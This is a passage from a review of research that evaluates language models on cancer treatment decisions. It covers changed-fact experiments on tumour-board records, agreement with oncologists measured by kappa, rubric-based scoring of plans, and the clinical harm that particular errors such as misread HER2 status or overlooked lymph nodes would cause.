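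Published thresholds for triple-negative tumours differ, so with real guidelines the right answer would also depend on the source. The change to 1.1 cm changes the right answer under a 1 cm cut-off but not under the ASCO review's 1.5 cm cut-off.

### Changing facts in tumour-board records

*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on cancer treatment. Turk used 224 cases prepared for tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI recommended treatments before and after a program edited each record.

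Turk decided in advance how the recommendations should change. For example, if a breast or stomach cancer went from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, the model should drop trastuzumab and other HER2-targeted drugs. Another language model scored each response 1 for dropping all of these drugs, 0.5 for dropping some or only hedging in the explanation, and 0 for leaving them unchanged.

| Edit | Edited records | Lowest model score | Highest model score |
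|---|---|---|---|
| Change HER2, ER or PD-L1 status | 129 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Add an earlier treatment that failed | 269 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Delete biomarker results | 80 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Add or remove past surgery | 306 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The first row shows that models often kept recommending drugs for a target the edits were meant to remove, but the edits were often incomplete. The records had a median length of about 80,000 characters, and the HER2 edit replaced only phrases such as "HER2-positive" and "HER2+". It would miss "HER2 3+" and leave any earlier trastuzumab in the list of medications. A model that read the whole record carefully might treat the new "HER2-negative" as a typing error, and it would score 0 for keeping the drugs.

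Medical annotators judged 37 of 100 sampled edits incoherent, and 29 of those were changes to surgery, so the very low surgery scores are weak evidence, although Turk found that they stayed low among the coherent edits. The biomarker changes are more trustworthy because the annotators' scores agreed fairly well with the language model's (a kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

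This experiment also lacked a paraphrase baseline, but the omission matters less here. Rewording might change a recommendation at random, but it is unlikely to remove only the HER2-targeted drugs.

Turk also compared these scores with how well each model matched the oncologists' agreed treatments. GPT-5 matched them best but ranked fourth at responding to edits, while Grok 4.20 matched them worst but ranked first at responding to edits. Turk describes the two rankings as nearly opposite, but with only six models, a correlation of −0.49 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The safer conclusion is that a model can match oncologists fairly well and still miss a changed fact.

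In a follow-up on 100 surgery edits, the models had to open the record one section at a time. Five of the six improved, and the best reached 0.27. GPT-5.4 opened mostly the same sections as the others but stayed at 0.05, so finding the relevant section was probably not its main problem.

No edit changed only the tumour's size or only the lymph node status. The closest edit changed the stage, which was possible in just five records. The experiment therefore can't show which treatment these models would select for the woman with the 0.8 cm tumour if the cancer had spread to her lymph nodes.

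### One changed fact in diagnosis and prognosis

A single fact may also have less influence in a long record. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) changed one vital sign or demographic fact at a time in 1,001 intensive-care notes, for example raising a heart rate from 89 to 120. Eight models predicted whether the patient would die in hospital and how long they would stay in intensive care.

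An edit changed the predicted survival in 4.4% of cases on average when the models saw the full notes, and in 21.9% when they saw only a short list of vital signs and demographics. The predicted risk of death also moved in the expected direction more often with the short list, in 88% of cases compared with 67% with the full notes.

The lower flip rate may not be a fault, because a fast heart rate is one sign among many in a full note, and nobody knows how many predictions it should change. Stability can also be misleading. GPT-OSS-120B was 93% accurate with the short lists and changed only 1.6% of its predictions, but a model that always predicted survival would also be 93% accurate, since 7% of the patients died.

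These are predictions of outcomes, and treatment guidelines make it much clearer when a plan should change. Still, the results suggest that a model may overlook involved lymph nodes in a full record even if it responds to them in a short list of facts.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changes the decisive findings in otherwise familiar cases. It contains 5,383 pairs of patients across 49 diseases, and the altered patient in each pair has a different disease from the original. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original patients correctly, but in 51.9% of those pairs it gave the altered patient the same diagnosis. It diagnosed both patients correctly in only 15.8% of all pairs. These figures imply that in another 19% of the pairs with a correct first diagnosis, it gave the altered patient a different but incorrect diagnosis.

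The design may exaggerate how often models fail to react to the changed fact. The team chose original patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally likely according to the source dataset, so a model that simply favours one of the two diseases could get the original patient right and the altered one wrong. However, four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and judged 96% of them valid, so most of the altered cases probably did call for a different diagnosis.

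The trap rate counts only pairs in which the model's first answer was correct, so it can make a weak model look robust. Among models working without extra agent software, Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had the lowest trap rate, at 36.7%, but got both patients right in just 3.2% of pairs. GPT-5 got both patients right more often than any other model in that group, although Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more likely to fall into the trap.

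MedEinst is about diagnosis, which has no simple equivalent of a 2 cm threshold. It is relevant to treatment mainly because a model might recognise a familiar kind of patient and give the usual plan despite an unusual fact.

### Knowing a fact and using it

A model may fail to react to a changed fact because it hasn't learned that the fact matters. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tried to separate this from a failure of reasoning. One of their patients has severe kidney disease and takes 1,000 mg of metformin, a diabetes drug, twice a day. The main question is whether this description supports the claim that the treatment will help her. A second question tests the relevant knowledge directly, by having the model judge whether the dose is dangerous with her kidney disease, which it is.

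Six models averaged 92% on the direct questions but 25% on the main ones. On questions that combined a drug, a dose and a patient's condition, they averaged 4%. Jullien and colleagues cite trastuzumab for a HER2-negative tumour as another example of such a combination. A model might know that trastuzumab treats breast cancer and still overlook that this patient's tumour lacks the drug's target.

The direct questions are easier because they point out the problem. The low scores may also depend on how the researchers labelled the answers. The models could say that the description supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and for the metformin patient only "contradicted" counted as correct. But metformin might still lower her blood sugar while endangering her, so "neither" is a reasonable answer. Guessing would score about 33%, so a score of 4% means the models consistently disagreed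 with the answer key. Poor reasoning or a different understanding of the labels could explain this. With only ten cases per task, the size of the gap is uncertain.

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues gave each model an exam question and one of the wrong options, and asked for the smallest realistic change to the patient that would make that option correct. In one question about a heparin dose, MedGemma 27B raised the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose from 1,500 units to the required 3,000.

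The six models succeeded in 228 of 900 attempts (25%). In 57% of the failures, the proposed change left the answer the same. A DeepSeek model answered 82% of the original questions correctly but succeeded in only 10% of its attempts, while MedGemma answered 87% correctly and succeeded in 63%. The overall success rate is hard to interpret because the target was the first other option on the list, and for some options there may be no small change that works. Language models judged whether the changes were plausible, and no clinician checked them.

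The idea would work well with a cancer guideline. Researchers could ask a model for the smallest change to the case of the woman with the 0.8 cm tumour that would lead the guideline to recommend drugs before surgery. Someone with the treatment table could mark the answers without judging what is plausible.

The counterfactual questions in *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues, 2025) have no such answer key. The paper's 99 questions about laboratory tests are divided equally among associations, interventions and counterfactuals. One counterfactual question is whether a smoker's HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, would still be 8.2 if she had never smoked.

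Four medically trained raters graded answers from OpenAI's o1 and a small Llama model. A majority approved 45 of 66 answers about associations, 60 of 66 about interventions and 54 of 66 about counterfactuals. The abstract describes counterfactuals as the models' weakest area, although the raters approved fewer answers about associations.

Nobody can know what this woman's HbA1c would have been, so the raters could judge only whether an answer was plausible. The same is true when the question is whether chemotherapy would have prevented a relapse, whereas an answer about which treatment a guideline assigns can be checked against the guideline.

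### When the supplied evidence or rule is wrong

Other experiments keep the patient's condition the same and change the evidence. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (*Faithfulness vs. Safety*, 2026) began with 203 questions about what randomised trials had found. In both the question and the trial reports, they replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as heroin. This produced 809 altered questions, including some in which the trial evidence favoured the object or toxic substance.

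Nine models had the option of answering "uncertain" about a treatment's effect. Without the reports, they did so more often for the replaced treatments than for the real ones, so they had some relevant knowledge. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer the evidence supported, however absurd the treatment. Even when the models were told to be sceptical, each one's average rate of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for the replaced treatments than for the real ones. Having another model flag the suspicious evidence helped only a little.

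The models were right in one sense, because the questions were about what "these studies" showed, and a model can report that accurately without treating it as true. Mo and colleagues don't propose one correct response to every such conflict. It is more worrying that the models rarely added a warning. For toxic substances, up to 80% of their explanations expressed no doubt.

Putting a guideline in the prompt carries a risk, because a model that follows the current version will probably also follow an outdated or wrongly copied one. If the text left out chemotherapy for node-positive patients, the model might leave it out too, without noting the omission.

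The simplified breast cancer guideline creates a similar conflict, because a model that applies it correctly leaves some patients with involved nodes untreated. In a clinic, a model should point out that the rule is unsafe. A single yes-or-no score can't measure both whether a model applies the rule correctly and whether it recognizes the danger, and training on that score alone could teach a model to apply a bad rule without objecting.

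Researchers could solve this by asking separately what the stated rule assigns and whether that agrees with accepted practice. For an untreated node-positive patient, a model should answer "neither treatment" to the first question and "no" to the second. If it answers the first by recommending chemotherapy, it has not followed the rule, even though the recommendation may be medically sound.

The models in this experiment usually followed the text they were given over their own medical knowledge. This makes it less likely that Phi-3 mini made so many mistakes on the simplified guideline because its medical knowledge overrode the stated rules. However, Phi-3 mini is smaller than all nine of these models, and a trial report is not a treatment rule. Researchers could test the explanation directly by replacing the names of the tumour types and treatments with invented ones and keeping the rules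 the same. If Phi-3 mini then made far fewer mistakes, its medical knowledge had been interfering, but if it made just as many, it was probably failing to apply the rules.

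## Comparisons with oncologists and tumour boards on real cases

Most studies of treatment selection give a model a summary of a real case, with the facts unchanged and the treatment decision left out, and check whether it recommends what the patient's doctors or tumour board chose. The share of matches is called the concordance. The first such studies, in 2023 and 2024, mostly tested ChatGPT-3.5 on a few patients or on invented cases. Newer studies include hundreds of patients, and two report agreement of 90% or more on some decisions. High agreement is less impressive if the doctors' decisions were easy to predict.

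### Agreement by chance

*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with a South Korean tumour board on 107 cases of bile duct and pancreatic cancer. The board chose chemotherapy for 77 patients (72.0%), surgery for 25 and something else for five. Always answering "chemotherapy" would therefore match the board in 77 cases. GPT-4o's first answers matched it in 78, GPT-5.2 in 73, Gemini 3 Pro in 72 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 52.

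Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
```

Expected agreement is how often the two sides would match if each kept its own mix of answers but assigned them to patients at random. The always-chemotherapy program's expected and observed agreement are both 72%, so its kappa is 0. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.43, because it also picked out some of the patients the board sent to surgery. By convention, researchers call a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

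Jo and colleagues also report an F1 score for each treatment, because a single kappa doesn't show which treatments a model gets wrong. The F1 score is high only if the model recommends the treatment to most of the patients who had it and to few others. The scores were 0.62 to 0.84 for chemotherapy but only 0.40 to 0.52 for surgery. Even the highest chemotherapy score only matches what the program that always recommends chemotherapy would get.

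The models also gave inconsistent answers to the same question. When Jo and colleagues asked each question four times, Gemini 3 Pro's later answers differed from its first in 13% of cases and GPT-4o's in 30%. Taking each model's most frequent answer raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement with the board from 49% to 66% and put Gemini 3 Pro ahead of GPT-4o. A study that asks each question once, as many do, may therefore rank models in the wrong order.

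### Chemotherapy for the most common breast cancer

For a breast tumour with hormone receptors and no excess HER2, the main question after surgery is whether to add chemotherapy to hormone therapy. In *Analysis of Large Language Model Decision Making*, Buonaiuto, Caltavituro and colleagues asked GPT-4o this question for 607 patients from Naples and 237 from a multicentre Italian study. All had taken the 21-gene test, and GPT-4o and the clinicians each gave a recommendation before and after the result.

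| | 607 patients | 237 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the test (kappa) | 68% (0.38) | 70% (0.40) |
| Agreement after the test (kappa) | 93% (0.81) | 90% (0.74) |
| Chemotherapy before the test: GPT-4o, clinicians | 38%, 58% | 43%, 54% |
| Chemotherapy after the test: GPT-4o, clinicians | 24%, 24% | 25%, 28% |

Before the test, GPT-4o recommended hormone therapy alone for 62% of the larger group, and the clinicians recommended it for 42%. At those rates, they would agree by chance on 0.62 × 0.42 + 0.38 × 0.58, or 48% of patients. They agreed on 68%, so the first kappa is (0.68 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or 0.38.

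These totals also show that most of the disagreements went the same way. GPT-4o and the clinicians differed on about 194 of the 607 patients, and for roughly 157 of them the clinicians recommended chemotherapy and GPT-4o did not.

That doesn't make GPT-4o wrong. In the larger group, its first plans matched the clinicians' final plans more often than the clinicians' own first plans did. After seeing the test result, the clinicians kept their first plan for only 56% of patients. GPT-4o kept its first plan for 68%, and its final plans differed from the clinicians' for 7%, so its first plan must have matched the clinicians' final plan for at least 61%. In the smaller group, the same reasoning gives a range of 50% to 70% for GPT-4o, against 63% for the clinicians, so we can't tell which was closer. Neither did well by this measure, since recommending hormone therapy alone to everyone in the larger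 group would have matched 76% of the clinicians' final plans.

The 93% agreement after the test is also less impressive than it seems, because the gene score largely determines the decision. In the larger group, 110 patients had a high-risk score of 26 or more, and the clinicians gave chemotherapy to 146 patients. If those 146 included all the high-risk patients, a rule of giving chemotherapy only to patients with a score of 26 or more would agree with the clinicians 94% of the time. GPT-4o may also have used the other facts, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether it did.

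Nodal involvement had no clear effect on how often GPT-4o and the clinicians disagreed before the test. After the test, they disagreed on 18% of node-positive and 8% of node-negative patients in the smaller group, with no clear difference in the larger one. After seeing the test result, GPT-4o kept its original plan less often for node-positive patients than for node-negative patients (52% versus 70% in the larger group, and 40% versus 69% in the smaller one). It may have recommended chemotherapy because nodes were involved, then dropped it when the test score was low.

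Many hospitals can't offer the gene test. *Large Language Models as Decision-support Tools for Adjuvant Therapy Planning* (Karabuğa, Büyükkör and colleagues, 2026) studied 411 Turkish patients who never had it, all with clear nodes and tumours between 0.5 and 5 cm. GPT-4o's recommendation matched the treatment the patient had received in 80.5% of cases (kappa 0.60), and agreement was slightly lower for OpenAI's o3 (kappa 0.55). The two models agreed with each other far more closely (kappa 0.88), so asking a second model would add little independent information.

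The disagreements were again mostly in one direction. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o differed from the clinicians on 80 patients, and that 67 of these had chemotherapy that GPT-4o would have left out. Most of the 67 were past the menopause and had intermediate-grade tumours with a low share of dividing cells. Karabuğa and colleagues suggest that the clinicians weighed experience, patients' wishes and caution as well as the listed risk factors. The dates may also explain some of the disagreements, because the clinicians made their decisions between 2020 and 2024, while the models were prompted to use current guidelines.

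### Whole treatment plans

A model can match clinicians more easily on a choice between two options than on a full plan with drugs, doses, surgery and radiotherapy. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for breast cancer treatment planning*, asked DeepSeek V3.1 and ChatGPT-5 for full plans for 213 patients at a hospital in Inner Mongolia. Three experts rated the plans from 1 to 5 without being told where each came from. DeepSeek's plans averaged 4.91, ChatGPT-5's 4.65 and those of the patients' own oncologists 3.82.

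The same models' plans rarely matched those of the oncologists. Only 23% of ChatGPT-5's plans and 24% of DeepSeek's were at least 60% similar to the oncologist's plan, the level at which the main drugs are the same. Both models would therefore look poor if judged on concordance alone, even though experts rated them above the doctors.

The ratings are probably biased towards the models. The oncologists wrote their plans between 2022 and 2024, but the experts judged them by 2025 guidelines. The experts also gave credit for doses, supportive care and warnings about risks. The models were told to include doses and precautions, whereas a doctor writing in a patient's record has less reason to spell them out. The oncologists also had to choose drugs that the patient could get and afford, but the case summaries didn't cover availability or cost.

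This is one of the few studies to report agreement by stage. The table gives the share of plans that were at least 60% similar.

| Stage | Patients | ChatGPT-5 and oncologist | DeepSeek and oncologist | The two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 24 | 4% | 13% | 92% |
| II | 75 | 23% | 25% | 73% |
| III | 70 | 19% | 21% | 71% |
| IV | 44 | 27% | 25% | 68% |

In Li and colleagues' counts, agreement by this measure was lowest in stage I, although they conclude that models and oncologists agree well in early disease and less as the cancer advances. The counts for the four stages don't add up to the published totals (43 matches for ChatGPT-5 instead of 49), so the comparison between stages is unreliable, but the low overall agreement is much clearer.

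The highest concordance for whole plans comes from *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* (Dindelegan, Poupel and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.5 made eight decisions for each of 86 patients at a Romanian centre, and 625 of the 688 decisions (90.8%) matched the reference.

| Decision | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Hormone therapy, radiotherapy, and targeted or immunotherapy (each) | 100% | 1.00 |
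| Surgery on the armpit nodes | 93.0% | 0.86 |
| Lumpectomy or mastectomy | 87.2% | 0.74 |
| Chemotherapy before surgery | 83.7% | 0.67 |
| Reshaping the breast during surgery | 82.6% | 0.65 |
| Breast reconstruction | 80.2% | 0.60 |

The perfect scores don't quite measure agreement with a tumour board, because the researchers based the reference answers for drugs and radiotherapy on international guidelines, and the coordinating breast surgeon confirmed them. GPT-5.5 was also told to follow those guidelines and could search the web. For surgery, the reference was the operation the patient had, and the model did worse, perhaps because a short text can't convey the shape of a breast or what the patient wants.

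The question about chemotherapy before surgery has a different flaw. Answers were scored against whether the patient had received this treatment, which the case summaries already stated because a surgeon would need to know. GPT-5.5's answer still differed from what was done for 14 patients. Since 60 of the 86 had treatment before surgery, always answering "yes" would have agreed 70% of the time. Dindelegan and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries revealed the answer, but they give no results by stage or nodal status, although 37 of their patients had involved nodes.

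### Questions on which experts are divided

At the St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference, specialists vote on questions that the evidence doesn't settle. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on 81 questions from the 2025 conference. Between 61 and 69 experts had voted on each. The models chose the experts' most popular answer 54% to 64% of the time.

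The four models together matched that answer 59% of the time, compared with 30% expected from random guessing. On two-option questions they scored 65% against 50% for guessing, but there were so few of these questions that the difference could be luck. They scored lower, 43%, on questions with five or more options, but guessing would have scored only 19%, so this result is better evidence of skill.

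Agreement was lowest, at 49%, on the 33 questions about hormone receptor-positive tumours, and highest, at 78%, on follow-up care. Only five questions covered HER2-positive disease and ten covered triple-negative disease, too few for a useful comparison. The strongest predictor of agreement was how united the experts were. The models matched them 75% to 100% of the time when they were nearly unanimous, but less than half the time when they were split.

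For 40 questions, at most two of the four models chose the experts' favourite. An oncologist reviewed the models' answers to these questions and found a gap in knowledge or reasoning in 18, a defensible alternative in 14 and a useful insight in eight. Thirteen of the 18 gaps concerned tumours with hormone receptors, and nine of those concerned CDK4/6 inhibitors, drugs that slow cell division. In seven scenarios no model mentioned NATALEE, a major trial of one of these drugs. One model used the trial correctly elsewhere, so it could find the evidence but didn't always apply it.

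Two of the eight insights show how models handle stage and lymph nodes. In one scenario, the patient had an intermediate gene score and four involved nodes, and models argued for chemotherapy because the trial behind the usual advice hadn't tested patients with that many. The node count was a deciding fact, and the models used it well. In the other, all four models used the patient's stage after drug treatment to judge whether she qualified for a CDK4/6 inhibitor, although the trials used the stage before treatment. Oseledchyk and colleagues count this as a reasonable argument for less treatment, but it could just as well be a mistake about which stage the rule refers to. A single reviewer, who knew both the experts' and the models' answers, made all these judgements.

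### Seventy-two patients and 1,147 criteria

Matching a whole plan is too strict if one detail differs, and matching only its main treatment is too lenient. de Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, scored each plan against a list of criteria instead. They used 72 real cases from a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil, 18 from each of the four stages, with a median of 15 criteria per case. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points:

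```
case score = points earned, including penalties / maximum positive points
```

In an invented example, a plan for the woman with the 0.8 cm HER2-positive tumour might earn 10 points for paclitaxel with trastuzumab, 6 for surgery first and 4 for checking her heart before trastuzumab, and lose 8 for hormone therapy, which can't help her. A plan with the right drugs and surgery but no heart check scores 16/20, or 0.8. If it also includes hormone therapy, it scores 0.4. A score of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of patients got the right treatment.

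The best system, which scored 0.594, used Claude Opus 4.8. The model could search the web and medical journals, create helper agents for parts of the problem, and pass its draft to a fact-checking agent. The next table compares this setup with simpler ones. The 0.594 is the published total, and the other totals are sums of the scores that de Almeida and colleagues give for each part of treatment.

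| Model | Alone | With journal search | With web search | With helpers and fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.55 | not tested | not tested | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Tools helped the stronger models a little, but searching journals made the weakest one worse. A model has to search for the right things and determine whether a paper applies to the patient, and a weak model may be misled by what it finds. The top score had a standard deviation of 0.025, so the differences among the three leading systems could easily be chance.

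Averaged over all the systems, scores were 0.545 for stage I, 0.481 for stage II, 0.441 for stage III and 0.534 for stage IV. With only 18 cases per stage, the gap between stages I and III is about the size of its standard error, so these results can't establish which stage is hardest. Stage III would plausibly be the hardest, because doctors have to combine preoperative drugs, surgery and radiotherapy, often for patients with involved nodes. The paper doesn't report separate results for tumour type or nodal involvement.

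de Almeida and colleagues also report that the models did best on drug treatment. The published scores for each part of treatment add up to the total, however, so drug treatment has the largest score partly because it has 39% of the criteria. If points were spread in proportion to the criteria, the best system earned about 62% of those available for drugs, 69% for surgery, 68% for radiotherapy and 47% for further tests. By that estimate its main weakness was ordering tests.

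The language model Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the criteria, and a grading model then decided which ones each answer met. Gemini 3.5 Flash could see each patient's actual treatment, which the systems under test could not, and could look up guidelines. This ties the criteria to real decisions, but they reflect one clinic's practice and may leave out something important or give it the wrong weight. The team didn't compare them with criteria written by doctors. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also one of the models under test, so its answers could have had an advantage, although Claude Opus 4.8 scored at least as well.

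The most useful evidence comes from an oncologist who checked every claim in ten answers written by Gemini 3.5 Flash with helpers and a fact-checker. The oncologist found 75 errors in 15 hours and 45 minutes of checking.

| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Right recommendation, wrong reason | 17 |
| Wrong or imprecise recommendation | 15 |
| Missing recommendation | 12 |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | 12 |
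| Overconfident statement | 8 |
| Right recommendation, incomplete reason | 5 |
| Outdated claim | 4 |
| Invented source | 2 |

A concordance study would have caught at most the 27 wrong or missing recommendations. It would have counted the 17 recommendations with wrong reasons as successes, although their explanations could mislead a doctor. Jo and colleagues also found that models' explanations were fluent whether or not the recommendation was right. Checking answers this thoroughly took more than an hour and a half per patient, so few doctors could do it for every answer. The counts come from one reviewer and ten answers, so they show the kinds of error better than how common each kind is.

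### Boards that depart from guidelines and experts who disagree

*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 and a German tumour board with the guidelines. The 30 patients had already had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer. GPT-5.4 had access to the guidelines and answered three times for each patient, and the majority answer counted. The model and the board each followed the guidelines fully for 21 patients, but not the same 21.

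| | Board followed the guideline | Board departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model followed the guideline | 17 | 4 |
| Model departed from it | 4 | 5 |

A concordance study would count the model as wrong on the four patients in the top right, even though it was the board that departed from the guideline. The board may have had good reasons, such as other illnesses that the case summary left out. The reverse could happen in the bottom right, where a model that made the same departure as the board would get full credit, whether or not the departure was justified.

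The model and the board both followed the guideline for 17 patients, not far above the 15 or so expected if their departures from it were unrelated. This is weak support for Krollmann and colleagues' suggestion that both had trouble with the same difficult cases. The model followed the guideline for all ten patients in stage I, five of ten in stage II, six of eight in stage III and neither of the two in stage IV. Krollmann and colleagues argue that chance agreement is negligible when many treatments are possible, so their kappa values for these groups equal the raw percentages. But a common choice after surgery is between chemotherapy and observation, so some agreement by chance is likely.

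Experts also disagree about whether a given plan is good. In *Evaluating the Concordance Between ChatGPT and Multidisciplinary Teams*, Umihanic, Osmanovic and colleagues (2025) asked four oncologists to rate GPT-4's plans for 91 breast cancer patients in Bosnia and Herzegovina against the tumour board's. The average rating was 3.31 out of 4, with higher ratings for tumours without hormone receptors. But agreement among the oncologists was 0.31, measured by a version of kappa for several raters. Umihanic and colleagues call this "moderate" agreement, but it counts as "fair" on the usual scale.

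As in CancerGUIDE, a model as good as a second oncologist might therefore score well below 100%, and one that matches a single oncologist almost perfectly may have learned that doctor's habits. Several independent opinions on each patient would be a better reference, because researchers could compare how often the model disagrees with the experts to how often the experts disagree with each other. They could also separately score the patients on whom the experts agree, where a mismatch is much more likely to be an error.

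### What real patients can't show about a changed fact

Even a perfect reference would contain only the decision for the patient as she was, so a match can't show whether the model would respond correctly if a fact about her case changed.

For example, suppose that 70 of 100 HER2-positive patients have tumours over 2 cm, and that six of the other 30 have involved nodes. Under the guideline in the first section, drugs come first if the tumour is over 2 cm or the nodes are involved, so 76 patients should get drugs first. A model that uses only tumour size would give drugs first to 70 and be wrong about the other six. Its concordance would be 94% and its kappa 0.85, which researchers would call almost perfect agreement.

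A changed-fact test would reveal this model's flaw, because reversing the nodal status of the 30 patients with smaller tumours would produce one wrong answer in each of the 30 pairs of original and altered cases. Adding more patients of the same kind wouldn't reveal it, because the concordance would stay at about 94%.

Real patients whose lymph nodes differ usually differ in other ways too, such as age, tumour grade or general health, and a model might be responding to one of those. Buonaiuto and colleagues come closest to isolating a single factor, because GPT-4o advised on each patient before and after her gene score was available. But each woman had only one score, so the study can't show whether a model that switched to hormone therapy alone after a low score would have recommended chemotherapy after a high one.

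The cases from these studies would still be a good starting point. Researchers could, for instance, change the nodal status in each of the 72 Brazilian cases and ask several oncologists to plan treatment for the altered patient without seeing the original. They could then check whether the model changes its plan when the oncologists do. De Almeida and colleagues tested no altered cases, but they expect that changes in wording or missing information would lower the scores.

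## Which treatment-selection errors harm patients

The harm from a treatment-selection error depends on which treatment the error changes and how much that treatment would have helped or hurt the patient. If a model overlooks involved lymph nodes, one patient may miss a drug that would have saved her life, while the same error may make no difference to another. Randomised trials measure a treatment's benefit or harm as an absolute difference, such as 9 fewer recurrences for every 100 women treated. These figures are averages for the kind of patient each trial enrolled, and no such trial exists for some patients, including those with very small tumours.

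### Misread receptor status

If a model misreads a HER2-positive result as HER2-negative, it leaves trastuzumab out of the treatment plan. *Trastuzumab for early-stage, HER2-positive breast cancer* (Bradley, Braybrooke and colleagues, 2021) pooled seven trials in which 13,864 women had chemotherapy with or without the drug. Over ten years, trastuzumab lowered the risk of recurrence by 9.0 percentage points and the risk of dying from breast cancer by 6.4 points. The true effect is probably larger, because 52% of the control patients in the largest trial and 36% in another later switched to trastuzumab.

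The misreading can also deprive a patient of chemotherapy, which everyone in these trials received. If her tumour has hormone receptors, a model that misreads it as HER2-negative might recommend hormone therapy alone.

In the opposite case, a woman with a HER2-negative tumour gets chemotherapy and about a year of trastuzumab, which has no target in her tumour. A few women in the trials had tumours below the HER2 cut-off, and Bradley and colleagues found no sign that the drug helped them. Trastuzumab can damage the heart, although deaths without a recurrence rose by only 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

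### A size threshold applied the wrong way

For node-negative, HER2-positive tumours, guidelines recommend chemotherapy and trastuzumab if the tumour is larger than 0.5 cm and leave smaller tumours to case-by-case judgement. A model that reversed this threshold would withhold the drugs from a woman with a 3 cm tumour and give them to a woman with a 0.4 cm tumour. Withholding them is clearly the worse mistake, because trastuzumab lowered the five-year risk of recurrence among node-negative women in the pooled trials by 5.7 percentage points, beyond any benefit from chemotherapy.

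The harm from omitting trastuzumab is much less certain for the woman with the 0.8 cm tumour from the first section, because most of the trials admitted node-negative patients only if their tumours were over 1 or 2 cm. Gouveia and colleagues put the risk of recurrence at five or more years below 10% for node-negative, HER2-positive tumours up to 1 cm. In the pooled trials, trastuzumab cut recurrences by about a third whatever the tumour's size. If the same were true for her, trastuzumab would lower her risk of recurrence by at most about 3 percentage points.

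Observational studies give a wider range. *Infracentimetric HER-2 positive breast tumours*, a literature review, describes a US series of tumours between 0.6 and 1 cm. At five years, 90% to 94% of treated patients were alive without invasive disease, compared with 68% to 86% of untreated patients. But survival without distant spread, the usual cause of death, was 94% to 96% with treatment and 94% without. Doctors chose whom to treat, so even the larger gap may not be due to the drugs. The evidence does not support a benchmark that marks "no trastuzumab" as a grave error for this woman.

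### Ignored nodal involvement

A woman with a 1.5 cm triple-negative tumour would usually have surgery first if her lymph nodes were clear. If cancer had spread to them, she would fit the entry criteria of KEYNOTE-522, a trial of the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab. All 1,174 patients had chemotherapy before surgery, and two thirds of them also had pembrolizumab before and after surgery. According to CancerNetwork's *Pembrolizumab Demonstrates Durable EFS and OS Benefit in High-Risk TNBC* (2026), 85.1% of the pembrolizumab group and 77.2% of the placebo group were alive after seven years. A model that recommends treatment without accounting for her affected nodes could therefore lower her chance of being alive after seven years by 7.9 percentage points, and possibly by more if she also misses the chemotherapy.

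For hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative breast tumours, the harm from a wrong decision about chemotherapy depends on whether the patient has gone through menopause. The RxPONDER trial compared hormone therapy with and without chemotherapy in women who had cancer in their lymph nodes and a multigene recurrence score of 25 or less. An Ontario guideline, *Clinical Utility of Multigene Profiling Assays in Early-Stage Invasive Breast Cancer*, reports the share of women alive and free of invasive disease after five years. Among premenopausal women, it was 93.9% with chemotherapy and 89.0% without. Among postmenopausal women, it was 91.3% with chemotherapy and 91.9% without, so chemotherapy made no measurable difference.

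If a model overlooks cancer in the lymph nodes of a 42-year-old with a gene score of 12, it may harm her by recommending that she skip chemotherapy, which would be reasonable if her nodes were clear. The same oversight would probably not harm a 65-year-old with the same tumour.

The seriousness of the harm to younger women is disputed. *Gene expression profiling tests to guide adjuvant chemotherapy decisions*, a systematic review, reports that chemotherapy lowered their five-year risk of distant recurrence by 2.4 percentage points. Davey and Kerin (2022), in *Using menopause status and 21-gene expression assay to inform chemotherapy benefit*, call the trial's conclusion superficial because overall survival improved by only 1.3 percentage points. That survival gap could still widen, because five years is a short time for this kind of cancer. ecancer reports that in TAILORx, the equivalent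 trial for node-negative women, those with scores up to 25 had more recurrences after the fifth year than before it.

### "And" read as "or"

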